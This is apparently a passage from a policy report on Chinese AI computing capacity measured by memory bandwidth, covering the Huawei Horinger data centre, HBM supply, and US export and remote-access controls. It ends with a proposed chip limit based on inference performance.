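- Reporters have also counted sellers on the Chinese grey market and recorded the size of their deals. Multiplying the two, with an allowance for buyers who import chips directly, gives 700,000.

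The methods share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. Trade records are a separate sign of smuggling. Epoch AI found that in 2024 and 2025, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China.

### Recounting the stock by bandwidth

The table uses ChinaTalk's chip counts and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate to measure the same stock by memory bandwidth. It assumes that chips smuggled in 2024 were mostly H100s and that those smuggled in 2025 were half H100s and half B200s, which roughly follows Epoch AI's estimate of the mix.

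| Chips in China at the end of 2025 | Number | H100s by arithmetic | H100s by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 (an A100 with slower links) | 319,000 | 100,000 | 190,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 1,790,000 |
| Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 290,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 620,000 |
| Smuggled NVIDIA chips | 466,000 | 660,000 | 630,000 |
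| Total | 3.6 million | 1.8 million | 3.6 million |

China holds 9% of the world's chip stock measured in H100-equivalents, but about 17% measured by bandwidth. These shares use Epoch AI's world totals of 20 million H100-equivalents and 70 million TB/s.

The United States' lead over China is therefore smaller in bandwidth than in arithmetic. If the United States has 72% of the world's arithmetic capacity, or 14.4 million H100-equivalents, it has 8 times as much as China. If American chips also have the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic as all chips outside China, the United States has the bandwidth of about 13.7 million H100s, or 3.8 times as much as China.

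The H20 accounts for almost all of the change. It makes up an eighth of China's stock by arithmetic and half by bandwidth. By the earlier server calculation, the H20s alone could run about 9 to 11 million K2.6 agents with long contexts, each at roughly 10 tokens a second. This assumes that every H20 still works and is used only for agents.

China's share may be slightly too low because the world bandwidth total dates from March 2026, three months after the Chinese counts. Leaving smaller Chinese makers and AMD out of the table could also make it too low. ChinaTalk counts 32,500 of AMD's compliant chips, while Tom's Hardware reports that AMD shipped 160,000 units to China in 2025 alone. However, comparing bandwidth could overstate China's capacity, because it assumes China's chips are as efficient as American ones, although most sit in eight-chip servers or depend on Huawei's software.

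China's share by bandwidth will probably fall unless it can import more chips with strong memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the total arithmetic capacity of NVIDIA's output. Half of them will be 950PRs, which have little bandwidth. Multiplying the number of each type by its bandwidth gives the equivalent of 1.15 million H100s, about 5% of the bandwidth that NVIDIA will ship. The gap between Huawei's arithmetic and bandwidth shares is much smaller than the gap between China's shares of the existing stock, because no Chinese chip combines weak arithmetic with strong memory on the scale of the H20.

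### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's Horinger campus is one place where outsiders can check estimates of Chinese computing power against visible buildings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to measure the cooling equipment, infers how much electrical power that equipment can support, and then estimates the number of chips from Huawei's sales. The first building was operating by June 2025, with about 19,000 H100-equivalents. Two more buildings had raised the total to 81,000 by August 2026, with 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment.

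According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish report on the study, the campus contains about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Epoch AI compared its power estimate with the site's 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. These figures confirm that the site has enough electricity, but not how many racks contain chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% do, which is the occupancy reported for the wider Horinger area.

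| Measure | Horinger's total | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 160 quintillion 8-bit operations/s | 81,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 349,000 TB/s | 104,000 |
| Memory capacity | 14 million GB | 174,000 |

Horinger has 7% of the arithmetic capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. If Colossus 2 used only GB200s, Horinger would have between 9% and 10% of its bandwidth and about 16% of its memory. If it used only GB300s, which have more memory, Horinger would have 11% of its memory.

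Horinger also uses power less efficiently than sites with the latest NVIDIA chips, which perform about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per watt, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate cited by Xataka. If those chips have the GB200's ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth, they provide about 1.8 times as much bandwidth per watt. A Chinese operator with plenty of electricity can make up for that by running more chips, but only if Huawei can supply them. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building with room for 100,000 newer Ascend chips is due to open.

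## Export controls on memory, bandwidth and interconnect

NVIDIA designed the H20 to fit under a US export limit that covered arithmetic performance but not memory. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these limits, has changed how it measures AI chips several times since 2022. The table lists the main rules and the chips that best show their effects.

| Rule | What it measures | Chips that show the effect |
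|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic and link speed together | H800: allowed, with the H100's full memory |
| October 2023 | Arithmetic, and arithmetic per unit of chip area | H20: allowed, with more memory than the H100 |
| December 2024 | Bandwidth density of HBM sold separately | Ascend 910C: lost its legal supply of foreign HBM |
| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth, link speed or the two combined | H20: stopped |
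| January 2026 | Arithmetic and memory bandwidth together | H200: eligible for a licence. B200: not eligible |
| November 2026 | Total arithmetic that a data centre rents to Chinese companies | H100 and H200: count the same |

### From link speed to memory bandwidth

The rules measure a chip's arithmetic performance as Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the operation's bit length. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832.

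In October 2022, the bureau began requiring a licence for chips that reached 4,800 on this scale and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. The A100 met both conditions, with 4,992 and 600 GB/s. NVIDIA then made the A800 and H800, versions with 400 GB/s links, for the Chinese market. A server with eight H800s can hold as many Kimi K2.6 agents as one with eight H100s, because both servers have the same amount of memory and the model fits inside one server.

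The October 2023 rule dropped link speed and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This stops a maker from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones that each fall below the TPP limit. A chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 needs a licence whatever its density. A chip with a lower TPP needs one if, for example, its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly avoids both of these limits, neither of which depends on memory.

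The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed export controls on memory itself because, according to the bureau, advanced AI models need the capacity and bandwidth that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides. The rule covers memory stacks that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Micron's *A perspective shift from computation to cognition* describes a current stack that holds 24 GB and delivers more than 1.2 TB/s. Over an area of roughly 120 square millimetres, its bandwidth per square millimetre is about five times the limit.

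The rule treated HBM already attached to a processor as part of that processor. NVIDIA could therefore still sell H20s with 96 GB of HBM each to China, while Huawei could no longer legally buy the same kind of memory for its own chips.

In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Intel reportedly told Chinese customers that the limits were 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for interconnect and 1,700 GB/s for the two added together. The H20's memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s. This was the first limit on finished chips that matched what long-running agents need. It lasted only a few months in practice, because by August the government was granting licences for the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

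### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA and AMD could sell the H200 and MI325X to China if the government received a 25% cut, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now review license applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth limit covers HBM, which is stacked DRAM. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s of bandwidth, and the MI325X has about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s of bandwidth.

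Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and their exports of a product to China cannot exceed half of what they have shipped to US customers. The tariff that collects the government's 25% also uses TPP and memory bandwidth. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, one of its categories covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a specified memory bandwidth.

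The licensing rule requires exporters to report memory capacity and link speed but limits neither. The MI325X has 256 GB of memory, compared with 180 GB on the forbidden B200. A server with eight MI325Xs could hold about 340 K2.6 agents with 128,000 tokens of context each, while one with eight B200s could hold about 210. After Epoch AI's corrections for real performance, each agent would write about 7 tokens a second on the MI325X server and about 12 on the B200 server, so the two servers would produce similar totals.

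The definition of bandwidth also leaves out SRAM. Groq's first chip reads its SRAM at 80 TB/s, but its total DRAM bandwidth is zero.

The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up the licences. But in July, the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES called deliveries negligible (Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

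By then, Beijing had become the main obstacle. It withheld approval for large imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese processors, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, but around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. In eight-chip servers, the waiting chips could hold about 10 million K2.6 agents with long contexts, nearly as many as all the H20s already in China could hold.

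NVIDIA's interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but she gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that NVIDIA had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* adds that Washington never agreed to sales of the newer Blackwell chips. In early December 2026, the January rule still allowed licences for the H200, but NVIDIA was no longer using them.

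### Why HBM is a choke point

Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix earned 50% of global HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. A government that can influence these companies controls most of the supply, and the US rule covers foreign-made HBM as well as American products.

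Every leading AI accelerator uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that ordinary DRAM is cheap and dense but too slow. HBM is expensive because its makers must stack the memory chips and connect them to the processor through very wide data paths. An older SemiAnalysis article, *The Memory Wall*, put HBM's price per gigabyte at three or more times that of standard server memory. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of the cost of AI chips by late 2025. HBM is also scarce enough to limit how many AI chips the world can produce.

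The number of HBM stacks translates fairly directly into the number of agents. A 24 GB stack could hold five 128,000-token K2.6 contexts if it stored nothing else. With the model's weights also in memory, an H200 server has room for about three contexts per stack and a GB200 rack about five. Keeping a million stacks out of a country would therefore remove room for 3 to 5 million agents, each with a context of this length.

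### China's own memory

No Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The closest is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation used in the H200 and B200. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests mass production could follow in 2027.

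Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E meets specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to two people quoted by The Standard. One of them said CXMT's memory performs more like HBM3, the previous generation. Chinese processors could still use it. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 144 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth. If the chip uses six 24 GB stacks, each has to deliver only 0.67 TB/s, the same as each HBM3 stack on an H100.

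Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it. This matters for any forecast because the memory could come from a new Chinese factory or a stockpile of foreign parts.

Chinese companies bought large quantities of HBM before the December 2024 rule. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that they had acquired about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs with eight stacks each. If a 910B needs four stacks, the 650,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs counted earlier would have used about 7.6 million, leaving a little over 5 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 750,000 chips in 2026, not counting the 950PR, which uses cheaper memory. Those chips would need as many as 6 million stacks, at up to eight each.

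On these figures, the stockpile would run out around the end of 2026, or sooner if other Chinese chip designers took a large share. The estimate is rough, but recent prices also suggest that memory is in short supply. Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in 2026 as memory costs rose, and buyers of HBM on unofficial markets can pay several times the normal price.

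After that, the number of Ascend chips depends mainly on CXMT. Its three factories can each process about 100,000 silicon wafers a month. Suppose CXMT used 5% of that capacity for HBM, each wafer yielded 500 memory dies and each stack needed eight:

1. In a year, 180,000 wafers would provide 90 million dies, or material for about 11 million stacks.
2. If 25% of the stacks worked, CXMT would have 2.8 million, enough for about 470,000 Ascend 950DTs.
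3. At SK Hynix's 70%, the same wafers would be enough for 1.3 million.

CXMT has not announced how much capacity it will use, and a shortage of stacking equipment could keep output far below that in the example. The example does show that CXMT has plenty of wafers. Its difficulty is turning them into working stacks, which it may learn to do with practice.

### The case for controlling memory

The argument that memory controls limit a rival's agents more than arithmetic controls do rests on four premises:

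1. Memory, not arithmetic, limits how many long-running agents a chip can serve.
2. The number of agents matters to the rival's progress.
3. The rival can't make or buy enough HBM elsewhere.
4. No other technology can replace HBM at a reasonable cost.

The table compares two ways a regulator could weaken the H200, to test the claim about what limits agents. It uses the earlier calculation for K2.6 with 128,000 tokens in every cache and no new input.

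| Version of the H200 | Agents on eight chips | Tokens per second for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 139 | 10 |
| 85% less arithmetic speed | 139 | 7–9 |
| Half the memory capacity and bandwidth | 14 | 10 |

Cutting arithmetic speed to the H20's level slows the agents a little. Halving the memory cuts their number by nine-tenths, because K2.6's weights still take up 500 GB and leave little room for caches. This example makes memory controls look more effective than they would on a larger system, since the model barely fits on the server once its memory is halved. On a 72-chip rack, halving the memory would roughly halve the number of agents.

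Agents that read a lot of new material would weaken the case further. If each read 6,400 new tokens for every 1,000 it wrote, the version with less arithmetic could serve only about 49 agents at 10 tokens a second, which is still more than 14.

The value of a large agent population is harder to establish, because a country with plenty of agents could still lack the chips to test their ideas. Supporters of memory controls can answer that memory also limits many experiments. Reinforcement learning, for example, requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempted solutions, which is the same work as serving agents.

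An HBM shortage also reduces arithmetic capacity, because a company can't finish a high-end chip without its memory. An export limit on arithmetic doesn't restrict memory bandwidth in the same way, so NVIDIA could supply the H20s that provide half of China's bandwidth. Huawei partly works around the HBM shortage by using the 950PR's cheaper memory for prefill and saving its HBM for decoding.

### Ways around a memory shortage

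Better software is the cheapest substitute for HBM. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash reportedly needs about a fortieth of K2.6's cache per token, a larger reduction than any likely cut in China's memory supply. Supporters of controls can reply that American companies can use the same methods, so the ratio of agents between the two countries stays the same. That reply addresses concerns about relative strength, but it does not help if the aim is to keep a rival below some absolute number of agents.

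Smaller caches also make export limits on arithmetic more useful again. Suppose a model had K2.6's 32 billion active parameters and V4.1-Flash's small cache. For agents with 128,000-token contexts, an H20 would have enough bandwidth to read caches for about 10,500 tokens a second, but enough arithmetic for only 3,000. An H100 would have enough bandwidth for 8,800 and enough arithmetic for 20,000. The H100 would therefore serve almost three times as many agents as the H20, whereas with K2.6 itself the H20 serves more. These figures leave out weight reads and the arithmetic of attention.

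Ordinary memory is another option, and CXMT already makes it in huge quantities. Its fastest mobile memory makes 10,667 million transfers a second on each data line, so a package with 64 lines moves about 85 GB/s. It would take 14 of these packages to match the bandwidth of one HBM3E stack and 94 to match that of a B200. A processor has too little room along its edges for that many connections. Slower memory can still store the caches of waiting agents, but this does not ease the bandwidth limit.

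Chips that rely on SRAM need no HBM, but holding a model as large as K2.6 can take thousands of them. For a country that is also short of advanced processors, switching to these chips would ease the HBM shortage but worsen the processor shortage.

Larger clusters make existing memory go further because more chips share one copy of the weights. Kimi K3 gains far more from this than the smaller K2.6 does. Fast links can therefore partly substitute for HBM when models are very large. The bureau removed its limit on them from the main chip rule in 2023. Huawei already builds its own links, although they are slower than NVIDIA's.

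### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can avoid a shortage at home by renting computing power abroad. Rented chips make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's usable stock. The October 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this included renting out time on the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

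The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now restricts this business. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau wants to prevent the "training or running" of advanced models. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts.

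The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers access through intermediaries and chips installed before the data centre took on a Chinese customer. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a company can't avoid the rule by having someone else run the model, because training or supplying models for restricted companies also counts.

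The threshold in the BIS remote-access rule measures only arithmetic. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million TPP in one data centre or a group of linked ones, and notes that the rule does not cover HBM sold separately. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the threshold to the peak arithmetic of about 750 H100s or H200s. In eight-chip servers, that many H100s could hold about 2,900 long K2.6 contexts, and that many H200s about 13,000. About 570 MI325Xs have the same total TPP and could hold around 24,000. A data centre could therefore run about eight times as many agents on MI325Xs as on H100s without using more of its TPP allowance.

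The H20 may not count at all, since the rule applies to chips above the 2023 thresholds and the H20 is below them.

The rule may also restrict training more than agents. A large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so the chips have to be in one place or in linked data centres. Agents can run at many separate sites, each just below the threshold. Splitting them up would not avoid the rule if officials treated the sites as linked, which they can do when data centres share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A company that sent its agents' requests to whichever site was free might meet that description.

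Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on physical shipments.

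Lawyers doubt that the bureau has the authority to restrict remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier guidance that providing computational capacity was not subject to the export regulations. The bureau had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control such services. It now claims that the 2023 rule already banned them. If a court disagreed, Chinese companies might regain access to rented chips while the controls on physical exports stayed in force.

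### Costs to allied firms

Export limits on HBM fall mostly on South Korean companies, because SK Hynix and Samsung earn more than 80% of HBM revenue. Both run some of their largest memory factories in China, where Beijing could retaliate against them. Supporters of the limits can point out that HBM is scarce everywhere, so as long as the shortage lasts, its makers can sell to other customers what they would have sold to China.

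NVIDIA makes the same argument about rented chips. It expects no loss of revenue from the remote-access rule, because it has more orders for new chips than it can fill. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures but not specified them.

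The controls also burden countries they don't target. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel, which can't qualify for one of the rule's exemptions. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule requires a licence and does not ban sales. Even so, a data centre in an allied country must investigate who owns its customers, because the supplier must otherwise assume a forbidden use.

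A more lasting drawback of the controls would be a stronger Chinese memory industry. CXMT made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, and is building two more factories. Most of that profit comes from ordinary memory during a global boom, not from the HBM controls, but the controls do guarantee CXMT customers for HBM that would otherwise be too expensive and too slow to compete. Supporters answer that Beijing wants an independent industry in any case, and its decision to keep out 600,000 H200s during a shortage is good evidence for this. On that view, the controls are most valuable in the years before CXMT's yields improve.

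### A limit on measured inference performance

A rule could limit how many agents a chip serves in a standard test, instead of limiting its specifications. Part of the testing system this would need already exists. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test samples from every shipment to China and confirm their TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity.

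Measuring how many agents a chip can run would be much harder than confirming these four figures. Chip makers normally want the highest benchmark score, but an exporter under a rule based on this measurement would want a low one and could submit badly tuned software. The choice of serving program alone can change a GB300's output almost fivefold. A buyer could install the better program after the sale but could not add HBM.

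The result would also depend on how fast the test required each agent to run, because the GB300's lead over the H200 varies with that speed. Part of that lead comes from the rack, so a laboratory that tested chips one at a time would not measure that part.

A calculated score would be more practical. The regulator would choose a reference model and context length, take the specifications the laboratory had confirmed, and apply a published formula. The table does this for K2.6 with full memory, using Epoch AI's corrections.

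| Eight chips | TPP per chip | Agents that fit | Tokens per second for all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 59 | 600–700 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 31 | 370 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 139 | 1,350 |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 344 | 2,300 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 209 | 2,600 |

A limit of 1,000 tokens a second would block exports of the H200, MI325X and B200 but allow the H100 and H20. Total processing performance (TPP) alone doesn't distinguish the H100 from the H200, and the H20's TPP is far lower than either's. Exporters would find it hard to manipulate a tokens-per-second score, because it depends on hardware that a buyer can't easily change.

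The bureau would have to update the reference model often. A score based on K2.6 would rank the H20 above the H100 for agents, while one based on a model with V4.1-Flash's small cache would rank the H100 higher. A chip maker could also design chips to score below the limit, as NVIDIA did with the 2023 limits. The bureau's safest option would be to calculate the score for several models with different cache sizes and apply the limit to the highest result. It would also need to keep a separate TPP limit for training.
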